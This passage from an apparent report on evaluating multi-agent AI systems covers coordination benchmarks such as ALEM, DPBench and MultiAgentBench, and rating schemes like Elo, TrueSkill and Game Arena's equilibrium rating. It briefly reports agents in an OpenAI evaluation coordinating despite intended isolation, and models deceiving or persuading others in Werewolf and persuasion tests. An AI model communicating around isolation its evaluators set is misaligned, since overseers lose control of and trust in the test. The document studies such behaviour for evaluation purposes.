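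A model can also refuse less visibly, by correcting a false statement it was asked to argue for. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its persuasion score. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A single success rate would make Sol look like a weak persuader, so evaluators should count refusals, corrections and failed attempts separately. All three counts are needed to judge how safe a model is as released. To judge what it could do with its safeguards removed, evaluators should look mainly at the attempts in which it argued as asked.

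## Measuring coordination separately from individual skill

Four agents raised $1,984 in the AI Village's first charity campaign, but according to the AI Village team, Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of it. The total doesn't show whether the other three helped Sonnet, got in its way or did nothing useful. Any team score has this weakness, because one strong agent can produce most of the result.

An evaluator can learn more by changing one thing about the team and running the task again:

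- Give the task to one agent alone, as a single-agent baseline.
- Switch off messages, which shows how much the agents gain from talking.
- Swap familiar partners, usually copies of the same model, for unfamiliar ones, which shows whether an agent can work with others that don't share its habits.

Tessera and colleagues made all three comparisons in ALEM, the survival world they introduced in June 2026. ALEM scores individual and joint achievements separately.

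### How agents depend on one another in ALEM

Three agents explore a world of nine levels, where they gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. On each turn, every agent chooses one action. It can also broadcast a message of up to 400 characters and write a private note for later use.

The agents depend on one another in three ways, which differ in how much time may pass between their actions:

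- **Simultaneous:** two or three agents must act on the same target in the same turn, for example by striking a rock from different sides.
- **Handover:** one agent starts a job, and another must finish it within a few turns.
- **Long-range:** one agent gathers wood for a pickaxe, which lets another agent mine stone much later.

Some simultaneous tasks fail unless enough agents take part. One agent can complete others alone, but acting together earns a bonus, so an agent has to decide whether to wait for its teammates. These requirements change with each new world, so agents can't memorise which trees or rocks require more than one agent.

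Each agent also specializes as a warrior, a forager or a miner. Specialists always succeed at their own jobs. Other agents can attempt those jobs, but succeed only with probability 1 − α, where the difficulty setting α is 0.3 on Easy, 0.6 on Medium and 0.9 on Hard.

Suppose a warrior tries to make a pickaxe, which is the miner's job. On Easy, each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, so the warrior needs 1.4 attempts on average. On Hard, each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, so the warrior needs ten on average, and its chance of having made the pickaxe after five attempts is only 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If the team needs just one pickaxe, the warrior might as well try on Easy, but on Hard it is quicker to leave the job to the miner as long as the miner can reach the crafting table in fewer than nine turns.

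Raising α also shortens the time allowed for a handover, from 9–17 turns on Easy to 3–6 on Hard, and makes tasks more likely to need all three agents. The map and the number of joint tasks stay the same, so a lower score on Hard can't come from fewer chances to cooperate.

### Two scores on the Hard setting

ALEM has 93 achievements, 27 of them for joint actions. The maximum reward is 376 points, with 217 for base tasks and 159 for coordination. A team earns the points for an achievement once, whichever agent unlocks it, so a single strong agent can earn the base points for the whole team, while coordination points require agents to act together.

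| Team on Hard | Base score | Coordination score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| Agents trained in ALEM for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Scripted team that can see everything | 7.3% | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |

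Each language model in the table played with two copies of itself. GPT-5.4 came second among the 13 models by total score, but tied for tenth by coordination score with Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model. GPT-5.4's team earned about 26 base points and 7 coordination points, while Gemma 4 26B's team earned about 13 and 15. The totals, roughly 32 and 28, show little of this difference.

GPT-5.4 had a low coordination score even though its agents traded materials more than any other team, about 49 times per evaluation across the three difficulty settings, compared with 29 for Gemini. All 27 joint achievements reward either simultaneous action or handovers. Trading makes agents depend on each other over longer periods, and its benefits show up mainly in the base score. The low coordination score is therefore evidence that GPT-5.4 was bad at tightly timed joint action, rather than at cooperation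 in general.

Gemma's score may understate its ability, because the harness could parse only 62% of its replies on Hard, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.4's and Gemini's. Gemma might have done better on both scores with a less strict reply format.

Gemini matched the trained agents without any practice, which is impressive because they had learned by trial and error in ALEM itself. However, its 95% interval is wide, from 13.5% to 21.5%. Gemini also received written rules and, during play, hints about how many agents each target needed.

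Tessera and colleagues wrote a scripted policy that controls all three agents and sees the whole map, but it earned only 17.0% of the coordination reward on Hard and 36.5% on Easy. A score below 20% is therefore better than it sounds. The nominal maximum may be far above what any team can achieve, so comparing a team's score with the scripted policy's is more informative than comparing it with 100%.

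Most language models scored about the same on every setting. Their average total was 6.1% on Easy and 6.2% on Hard, while the trained agents fell from 21.4% to 15.3%. Teams that rarely manage a joint action have scores that can't fall much when the timing gets tighter, so the difficulty setting is informative only for teams that already coordinate fairly well.

#### The human pilot

The three human players in the table were study authors. They played one session on Hard and stopped after 455 of the 10,000 turns allowed, with all three still alive. In their one session on Easy, they scored 26.6% before all three died on turn 478. One session per setting is too few to show how much their scores would vary.

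The human players shared a keyboard and could talk throughout, so each could hear what the others were about to do in the same turn. The agents send their messages together with their actions, so teammates read the messages a turn later. This gave the human players an advantage in simultaneous tasks, but they still scored only slightly higher than Gemini on coordination. On the other hand, they had no practice round and used less than 5% of the available turns, so they would probably have scored higher if they had kept playing. They led Gemini by much more on base tasks, with 24.4% against 13.8%.

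### One agent against three

Tessera and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B alone and in teams in the same world to measure how much teamwork reduces its reward. Alone, it earned 12.8% of the base reward. Three copies earned 11.4% when the world had no specialist jobs or joint tasks, 10.1% with specialist jobs added, and 7.3% in the full Hard version. The intervals for neighbouring steps overlap, but the total drop from 12.8% to 7.3% is 43%.

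Some of this drop probably comes from the agents spending their time differently. In the full version, the team also earned 8.8% of the coordination reward. If the maximum base reward was the same throughout, the single agent earned about 28 points and the team about 30, including 14 from coordination.

Another experiment with the same model supports this explanation. When the team had a guide to the game but no coordination rules or hints, it scored 10.1% on base tasks and 0.7% on coordination. With the rules and hints, it scored 7.3% and 8.8%. The two scores are separate, but time spent on coordination leaves agents less time for base tasks, so the base score does not measure individual skill alone.

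Three agents barely outscored one in ALEM. Similarly, in the AI Village team's few trials, a single agent did about as well as the whole Village. If that result holds, it reflects poorly on the Village, which had 11 agents running at once by the end of 2025.

The AI Village team suspects that its best agents may be more capable alone. One possible reason is that some goals can't make use of more workers. Another is that strong agents lost time to weaker ones, as when o3's false contact list occupied everyone, or when Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken interfaces made other agents doubt their own computers. The team could test this by giving the same goal to the strongest agent alone, to that agent with one partner, and to the full group.

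A fair single-agent baseline also needs the same token budget as the multi-agent system. Eleven agents make many more model calls than one, and a single agent with eleven times its usual budget could try several approaches and keep the best. *MAC-Bench* (November 2026) compares one agent with four multi-agent systems on 48 business and software tasks, all under the same limit of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens, depending on the task. The limit covers every model call, so messages between agents leave fewer tokens for the task itself. Each system runs only once per task with each model, so results on individual tasks are unreliable.

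Giving a team the same total computing budget as a single agent tests whether the team uses computing efficiently. If every agent on the team gets that full budget, the comparison tests only whether extra agents help at all, regardless of how much more computing they use. A team could easily pass the second test and fail the first, so published comparisons should state which one they used.

### Taking away messages, notes and reasoning

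Tessera and colleagues also removed parts of the scaffold, one at a time, from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B on Hard.

| What they removed | Gemini: coordination | Gemini: base | Gemma: coordination | Gemma: base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5% | 13.8% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| Messages | 5.3% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| Private notes | 13.1% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning | 9.7% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 4.6% |

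Without messages, both models lost more than half of their coordination score, while their base scores changed much less. Reasoning affected both scores for both models, as one would expect of a general ability. (Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so the researchers set it to the lowest level.) A single total score would fall both without messages and with less reasoning, so it couldn't be used to tell the two effects apart.

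Private notes seem to have helped only Gemini, which often used them to plan several turns ahead. Gemma mostly recorded its position and condition, which it would see again on the next turn anyway.

Talking may have helped by letting the models coordinate the timing of their actions. In a labelled sample, 35.7% of Gemini's messages did this, compared with 21.7% of Gemma's. Both models mostly announced plans and gave instructions. Fewer than 2% of their messages contained a question, so they rarely checked whether a teammate had understood.

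One early message from Gemini shows why such labels can't replace a score based on actions. Gemini proposed that all three agents cut down a tree together and assigned each a side, which Tessera and colleagues call a complete proposal. But the message is logged as coming from agent 0, and it assigns the north side to "Agent 0", apparently meaning agent 1. A judge who reads only the message would probably give it full marks, although agent 1 might not have known where to stand.

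The comparison also depends on the agents having no other way to communicate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Before treating a run as free of communication, an evaluator should check shared files, public records and any other place where one agent can leave information for another.

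### When the individual task is trivial

A designer can make the individual work so easy that nearly every failure must come from the group, rather than score individual and joint work separately. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the Dining Philosophers, a classic computer science problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent can eat only when it holds the forks on both sides. On each turn, it can grab the left or right fork, put down whatever it holds, or wait. If every agent grabs its left fork at once, each holds one fork and none can eat, which is called a deadlock.

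When the agents took turns, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never deadlocked. When they all had to choose at once without messages, the results were much worse:

| Agents | Runs with a deadlock | Meals per turn, whole table |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 13.3% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.27 |
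| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0.15 |

Every model deadlocked more often than agents that chose at random, though for GPT-5.2 the difference could be chance. But an evaluator who reported only deadlocks would miss that GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok served about 50% more meals than the random agents (last column). Random agents probably avoid deadlock by constantly dropping forks, which also stops them from eating.

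Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to help Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. One round of messages before each action had little effect, and 86.7% of runs still deadlocked. With three rounds, none of the 20 runs did. In a single round, all agents announce their plans at the same time and can't revise them, so the original problem remains. With more rounds, they can notice a clash and change their plans. Studies that compare agents with and without messaging should therefore report the number of rounds, because a one-round test could wrongly suggest that communication doesn't help.

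One paragraph of instructions worked as well as three rounds of discussion. Gemini never deadlocked when even-numbered agents had instructions in the prompt to grab the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. Asking the agents only to think about what the others would do reduced deadlocks to 5%.

Doubling the number of agents at the table to ten also cut Gemini's deadlock rate, to 10%. The lower rate doesn't by itself show better teamwork, because a deadlock requires every agent to be stuck, which is less likely with more agents. Meals per agent show more reliably that teamwork improved. Each agent ate about 0.11 meals per turn at the larger table, compared with 0.03 at the smaller one.

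Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines whether a model coordinates. The protocol's effect is well supported for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but ruling out capability goes too far. Under the same protocol, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini in 90%, a gap too large to be chance. The extra rounds and new prompts were also tested only on Gemini. A safer conclusion is that a coordination score reflects both the model and the protocol, much as any agent's score reflects both the model and its scaffold.

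### Scoring teamwork from the transcript

Most tasks don't have forks to count, so evaluators often ask a language model to judge the teamwork. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, did so in six settings, including research proposals, coding, building in Minecraft and the hidden-role game Werewolf. They divided each task into milestones, and a model recorded which agents contributed to each one. For N agents and M milestones, the score is

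(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

where n₁ is the number of milestones that the first agent contributed to, and so on. Consider three agents and four milestones:

| How the team works | Milestones per agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 4, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| The agents divide the milestones between them | 2, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| Everyone works on every milestone | 4, 4, 4 | 1.00 |

The formula gives the same score to a team in which one agent does most of the work and a team that divides its work well. It also gives full marks to agents that all work on everything, even if they only duplicate each other's work.

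The score also penalises larger teams. If every milestone has one contributor, a lone agent that reaches them all scores 1, while a team of seven scores 0.14. Zhu and colleagues found that the score fell as the team grew from one agent to seven. They attribute this to the growing complexity of collaboration, but the formula could account for part of the fall. Reporting how many milestones the team reached separately from how evenly the agents shared them would avoid both problems.

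MultiAgentBench scores task performance and separately uses a model to rate the agents' communication and planning. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B received the highest coordination rating of the five models, 75 out of 100, but had the lowest task score, 0.21. GPT-4o-mini's rating was 61.5 and its task score 33.6. Zhu and colleagues infer that good coordination can't make up for poor execution, but the judge may instead have rewarded orderly discussion that never led to coordinated building. Rating text can't show which explanation is right, whereas awarding points for joint actions, as ALEM does, could. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, but the measure would have the same problem with newer ones.

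### Unfamiliar partners

Copies of one model may coordinate partly because they tend to make the same guesses. Tessera and colleagues therefore tried six mixed teams on Hard and compared each with the average score of its three models when each played with copies of itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two sizes of Gemma 4 scored 17.5%, 9.5% and 8.8% on coordination with their own copies, an average of 11.9%. Together they scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior, and 8.6% when all three changed roles, with Gemini as the miner.

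All six mixed teams coordinated worse than their baseline, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, while five of the six did better on base tasks. Tessera and colleagues suggest that mixed teams may have trouble aligning how they communicate and plan.

A simpler explanation could account for both results. Suppose a strong agent does its part of any job with probability 0.9, a weak agent does so with probability 0.5, and the agents act independently. A joint task requires all three agents to do their part, while a base task requires only one to succeed.

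| Team | Joint task: all three succeed | Base task: at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong agents | 73% | 99.9% |
| Three weak agents | 13% | 88% |
| Average baseline for one strong and two weak agents | 33% | 92% |
| One strong and two weak agents together | 23% | 98% |

The mixed team does worse than its baseline on joint tasks, where weak members hold back the whole team, and better on base tasks, which one strong member can complete alone. This happens even though no member in this example misunderstands another. To test for clashing habits, an evaluator could mix models that coordinate about equally well with their own copies, such as Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B. If that team still did worse than its baseline, differences in skill would be a less likely explanation.

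The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, tested agents with partners they had never met. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted scaffolds. Every scaffold ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, so no team could win by using a stronger model. The agents were tested in scenarios where they could benefit from cooperating but their interests partly conflicted. In these scenarios, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants played short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

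The organisers combined the agents with strangers in two ways. In visitor scenarios, the tested agent joined a group made up mostly of strangers, so it had to work out their customs and fit in. In resident scenarios, a few strangers joined a group made up mostly of copies of the tested agent. When the strangers were selfish, these scenarios tested whether the copies could keep cooperating without letting the strangers exploit them.

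The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible result) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. Scores were typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for social skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions.

Several participants said their agents had done much better during development. Smith and colleagues suspect that these agents were too closely fitted to the practice scenarios. The final scenarios had new places and times as well as new partners, so the drop doesn't show how much the unfamiliar partners mattered. Gemma 2 9B also sometimes produced irrelevant text, and the average is weak evidence of what models from 2026 could do.

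The contest, like the vending agents' price agreements, required a decision about whose cooperation counts, because a successful strike benefits the workers but harms their boss. Smith and colleagues partly avoided this difficulty by defining in advance which choices were cooperative in each scenario.

An evaluator could isolate the effect of unfamiliar partners by running a scenario twice from the same starting point, first with copies of the tested agent and then with unfamiliar agents of similar skill. Repeating both runs with messages switched off would show whether the agents adapt to unfamiliar partners by talking to them or only by watching them.

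## Ranking models from games with many players

The simplest way to rank models is by win rate, the share of games each one wins. Win rates are easy to misread when a game has many players. An average player wins at most one game in seven in seven-player Diplomacy, but about half its games when two teams compete. A model that meets weak opponents will also have a better record than an equally good model that meets strong ones. Duffy and colleagues avoided this problem in Diplomacy by giving every model the same six opponents. In most arenas, models play one another instead, and the evaluator uses a rating system to account for each opponent's strength.

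### Elo

The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A player rated 1600 has an expected score of 0.64 against a player rated 1500, meaning it should win 64% of games if there are no draws. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings move. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. With K at 32, the higher-rated player gains about 11.5 points for a win and loses about 20.5 for a loss. If it wins 64% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out and its rating stays around 1600.

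Updating ratings after every game suits human players, whose skill changes. A fixed version of a language model doesn't improve between games, so an evaluator can fit one set of ratings to all the results at once. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this for chess on a platform that Google DeepMind runs with the competition site Kaggle. Only differences between ratings matter, so they set the rating of the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to 0. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rating, 1325.

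Elo compares two players at a time. For a larger game, the evaluator has to break each result into pairs, for example by counting every winner as having beaten every loser. If a side of six beats a side of two, one game produces twelve pairwise wins, and a weak player on the winning side gets two of them, the same as a strong one.

### TrueSkill

TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed, stores a best estimate of each player's skill (the mean) and the standard deviation of that estimate (the uncertainty). A new player starts with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3, or about 8.3, so its true skill could plausibly lie between about 8 and 42.

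A result moves a player's mean further when the estimate is more uncertain. Under TrueSkill's usual settings, with no draws, if one new player beats another, the winner's mean rises from 25 to about 29.2 and the loser's falls to about 20.8. Both uncertainties drop to about 7.2. If both players had a mean of 25 but had already played enough to bring their uncertainties down to 2.8, the same result would move each mean by only about 0.9.

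TrueSkill compares teams by adding up their members' skills. It can also use the finishing order of several players or teams, so the same method works for a duel, two teams of two or a six-player contest. When a team wins, the members whose skill estimates are least certain gain the most. But if two agents always play on the same team, the evaluator can't tell which is better, however many games they play, and so has to keep changing the teams.

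*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with games for two to six players. It used TrueSkill, partly because the agents played different numbers of games. The competition ran on TextArena, a collection of text games that keeps a separate rating for each game because an agent that bluffs well may plan poorly.

### The same model in a different pool

Both systems assume that a player's strength is a single number, which isn't true of every game. In Colonel Blotto, one of the MindGames events, two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields, and whoever wins more fields wins the round. With six troops each, a split of 3-2-1 beats 2-1-3, which beats 1-3-2, which beats 3-2-1.

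Suppose that agents A, B and C each favour one of these splits, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Every agent plays every other equally often. Someone then enters three more copies of B:

| Opponent pool | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of each agent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three extra copies of B | 62% | 50% | 38% |

None of the agents has changed, but A now plays four opponents that it usually beats and one that it usually loses to, for an average of (4 × 70% + 30%) / 5 = 62%. C plays four that it usually loses to and one that it usually beats.

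Elo ratings don't fix this. Ratings fitted to the larger pool put A about 143 points above C, which implies that A should beat C in 69% of their games, but C wins 70% of them. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that redundant entries can bias Elo ratings, intentionally or not. Real pools often contain several models from one company, which may behave similarly enough to act as partial copies.

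Scheduling doesn't solve it either. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which launched Game Arena in August 2025, promised an all-play-all system with over a hundred matches between every pair of models, though the chess results of 2026 rest on 40 games per pair. Such a schedule prevents a model from rising because it drew easy opponents, but it doesn't affect which models are in the pool, and A, B and C were already playing all-play-all.

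Game Arena's two-player poker results show how much one opponent can affect a model's ranking. Grok 4 came third of ten by chips won, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its position to large margins in favourable matchups. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, by far the weakest player by chips won, and might have ranked lower in a pool without it.

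Ratings from separate pools aren't comparable. In the social deduction track of MindGames, the winner among small models finished with a rating of 27.2, while the winner of the division open to models of any size finished with 13.9. The small model could still be the weaker one, since the two agents had mostly played different opponents.

An evaluator can check for pool effects by publishing the head-to-head results and recomputing the ranking with each model, or each company's models, left out in turn. Looking for cycles like the one among A, B and C also helps, but it takes many games. In the hidden-role game Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles among eight models over 31,472 games. When they drew samples of 1,000 games from the same data, they found about two cycles per sample, so a cycle in a small tournament may well be noise.

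### Wolves and villagers

Werewolf adds a difficulty that Blotto doesn't have, because its two sides have different jobs. A few players are secretly werewolves and know one another, while the rest are villagers who don't know who is who. Each night the wolves choose a victim, and each day the survivors debate and vote to expel someone. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) uses the game to test language models with eight players: two wolves, four plain villagers, a Seer who can learn another player's role each night, and a Doctor who can protect someone from the wolves. Game Arena uses the same mix of roles.

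If one side has an advantage, a player's record depends on which side it was assigned. Under standard rules, Game Arena's villagers won 73.4% of 500 games in which Gemini 3 Pro controlled all eight players. At that rate, if two equally good players each play 20 games, the one on the village side 16 times can expect to win 64% of its games, and the one on the village side 14 times can expect to win 59%.

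The villagers had an advantage because the Seer announced itself at once and the Doctor then protected it every night. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues barred the Doctor from protecting itself or choosing the same player two nights in a row. They also changed the rules so that a tied vote expelled nobody, and rotated who spoke and voted first. After these changes, the villagers' win rate fell to 56.7%. The team tuned the rules on a single model, which later topped the ranking, so the check is worth repeating with another company's model in all eight seats.

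Wolves and villagers have different jobs under any rules, so Foaster's Werewolf benchmark gives each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Its games have six players. In the games it describes, one model plays both wolves and another plays the whole village, so neither has to share credit with another model on its side. GPT-5 led the first tournament, held in 2025 with seven models, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS came last.

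Foaster treats the wolf rating as a measure of manipulation and the villager rating as a measure of resistance to it. Wolves also win when villagers reason badly on their own, so this interpretation is reasonable only as a first approximation. Foaster also records voting intentions before and after each daytime message, which are better evidence of persuasion than the wolf rating. Models with similar ratings can also play very differently. Two versions of Kimi K2 have wolf ratings of 1168 and 1172. The older one made bold false claims, such as pretending to be the Witch (a villager with special powers) after it let slip whom the wolves had attacked. The newer one tended to sacrifice its own partner to look innocent.

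Small differences between Foaster's ratings mean little. Foaster reports ten matches per pair, while The Decoder reports ten per role. Even if The Decoder's higher count is right, each of the seven models played only 60 games as wolves. For a model that wins about half its games, the 95% margin of error is then roughly 90 Elo points either way. Grok 4 Fast's wolf rating of 1242 is 74 points above the older Kimi K2's, a gap that chance could explain if Grok 4 Fast played a similar number of games.

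Separate ratings still mix the model's skill with the advantage built into its side. *SocialGym* (2026) estimates that advantage by having agents play at random in six hidden-role games. In Chameleon, where one player bluffs about a secret word, all ten models had higher ratings on the bluffing side. Random play already favoured that side by 200 points, and the models added 138 on average. Without the random baseline, an observer might have attributed the whole gap to skill at deception. In Undercover, a similar game, the models were 282 points better on the majority side than random play would predict. The correction is approximate because random players don't talk sensibly, so a side that depends on talking may look weaker than it is.

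### Game Arena's equilibrium rating

A leaderboard usually needs one number per model, so someone has to decide how much each role counts. A plain average gives the village side three quarters of the weight because that side fills six of the eight seats. Game Arena calculates the weights for its *equilibrium rating* with a method based on that of Liu and colleagues.

The calculation starts with each model's win rate in each role. It then treats the evaluation itself as a game with three players:

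1. The first player picks a model and scores its win rate in the chosen role minus the rival model's.
2. The second player picks the rival and scores the opposite.
3. The third player picks the role and scores the size of the gap, whichever model is ahead. It therefore prefers roles that separate the models.

A hypothetical referee draws a role and two models according to fixed odds and privately tells each player which choice to make. The odds form a *correlated equilibrium* if no player could expect to do better by ignoring the referee. Many sets of odds can satisfy this condition, so Game Arena uses the most evenly spread one. A model's rating is its average performance across the rivals and roles that these odds produce.

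As a simplified example, suppose a model wins 50% of its games as a wolf and 62% as a villager, while its rival wins 40% and 60%. Weighting each role by its share of seats gives the model a lead of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 points. If the equilibrium draws the wolf role 70% of the time because that role separates the models better, the lead becomes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points. The real calculation also gives less weight to differences based on noisy win rates, so a lucky streak in a rare role can't dominate the result.

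Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced the first Werewolf leaderboard, dated 22 January 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on top. The ratings that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published in September 2026 cover models available that February:

| Model | Equilibrium rating (95% interval) | Elo from the same games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 |
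| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 |

The top rating is close to zero because the equilibrium favours strong rivals, and no model can do much better than break even against them. A rating of −5% means that a model does worse than break even, not that it wins 5% of its games.

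Elo and the equilibrium rating put the models in the same order, as did two voting methods that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried. The equilibrium rating mainly changed the gaps between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only 14 Elo points behind Claude Opus 4.5 but well behind it on the equilibrium rating. One likely reason is that Sonnet did badly as the Seer, a role that makes up one seat in eight.

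The Elo column also shows that one player has little influence on the result of a team game. The best model is rated 151 points above the worst, so it should win about 70% of the games in which they are on opposite sides. In chess, the gap between first and last is 1325 points, which implies a near-certain win.

The equilibrium rating still depends on the opponent pool. Liu and colleagues designed their method to resist redundant entries, but Game Arena applies it to win rates that already average over all of a model's opponents. In the example with extra copies of B, the calculation would start from 62% for A and 38% for C, and A would still come first. Protection against copies requires starting from separate results against each opponent, which is difficult when eight players share a table.

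Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also estimated how a team's win rate changes when one model replaces another, which measures individual contributions more directly. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro raised the estimated win rate in every role. Simpler statistics, such as voting accuracy, were less useful. Players tend to agree on a target before the vote, so nearly every model voted with the successful majority nearly every time, whether or not it had worked out the truth itself.

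Google runs the platform and its models lead this table, so the raw games are worth checking. Kaggle has published them, along with the code. GPT-5.2 came first in poker on the same platform and Gemini 3 Pro came eighth of ten, so the platform as a whole doesn't simply favour Google's models.

### What the MindGames competition measured

In the MindGames competition at NeurIPS 2025, 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games. After an open ladder, the teams froze their agents, and the organisers reset the ratings for a final stage of 4,264 games. Wang and colleagues then audited their own leaderboard by checking how often games went wrong because an agent made an invalid move.

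| Game | Players | What follows an invalid move | Final-stage games with an error | What the ranking mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | One retry, then a forfeit | 8.5% | Strategy |
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | The software enters "cooperate" | None recorded | Strategy, with errors hidden |
| Codenames | 4, in two teams | The game ends at once | 38.6% | A mixture of strategy and rule-following |
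| Secret Mafia | 6, on two sides | One retry before a fatal error; some errors corrected silently | 50.3% | Surviving other agents' errors |

Colonel Blotto gave the cleanest results. The top three small-model agents caused no errors in 446 games. The results can still depend on which agents are in the pool, and the team RLGaming reported that its trained agents had overfitted to particular troop allocations.

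In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents talk, then privately choose whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the others, over several rounds. The game's perfect record is partly an artefact, because an agent that writes nonsense appears to cooperate, much as a garbled reply in AI Diplomacy appears to be a cautious hold. A rival that defects in that round collects the reward for betraying a cooperator, even though the agent never chose to cooperate.

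In Codenames, a spymaster gives one-word clues and a partner guesses which words on the board they refer to. All 339 errors were illegal clues that gave away a hidden word. In the small-model division, the entry from the team STARS caused an error in 17 of its 69 games, while the entry from In2AI did so in only 4. In2AI's higher Codenames rating may be due partly to better clues and partly to fewer illegal ones.

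**Secret Mafia** is similar to Werewolf, with two mafia members among six players. Agents often lost track of the game and made moves that were no longer valid, including 45 attempts to protect a player who was already out. RLGaming's agent, which came first among the small models, made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while another agent made one in 129 of them. Many of these errors had no serious consequences, but 61 of the 130 games ended because another agent made a fatal error.

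Suppose all 61 counted as wins for RLGaming's agent and its own 4 fatal errors counted as losses. If it then won half of the remaining 65 games, as an average player might, its win rate would still be 72%. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a full game, which left little time to deceive anyone or detect a deception.

But avoiding errors doesn't explain the whole order. The third-placed agent, from the team Odyssean, caused no errors in 106 games and still finished almost nine TrueSkill points behind RLGaming. The ranking alone isn't enough to tell whether the gap came from skill at deduction, luck with roles or a different mix of opponents. Roles did matter, since the mafia side won more often than the others. The advantage is reversed in Game Arena's eight-player Werewolf, so an evaluator can't assume that an imbalance in one version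 of a game holds in another.

Which agents looked stronger also depended on whether they were compared by rating or by total reward. In Secret Mafia, small-model agents had positive TrueSkill ratings but total rewards near zero, while agents in the unlimited division had higher rewards and lower ratings. Wang and colleagues suspect that opponents' failures inflated the small models' ratings. The mismatch between ratings and rewards alone doesn't prove this, because evenly matched opponents would also keep total rewards near zero.

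### Reporting errors beside ratings

Suppose two equally skilled players meet in a long series with no draws. One forfeits 20% of the games by making an invalid move, and the other never forfeits. The player who never forfeits wins those 20% and half of the other 80%, or 60% in total. That player's Elo rating would be about 70 points higher, although neither player is better at the game itself.

Errors can also reverse a ranking. If the careless player won 60% of the games it completed, it would win only 48% overall (0.8 × 0.6) and rank second.

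Dropping every game with an error is a poor solution, because following the rules is part of what people want from an agent, and errors often go with weak play. In Game Arena's chess games, the strongest models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 needed more than five, mostly later in the game when positions were harder. Games without errors may also be shorter and easier. In Secret Mafia, dropping every game in which any player made an error would leave RLGaming's agent with only one game.

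A better approach is to publish the rating together with the following:

- The number of games in which the model made an error, and the number in which another player did.
- The number that ended because of the model's own error, and the number that ended because of someone else's. In a team game, an error by a partner should have its own count.
- The win rate in games that ended normally, next to the overall win rate, with the number of games behind each.
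- How far into the game the forfeits came.
- The win rate in each role.
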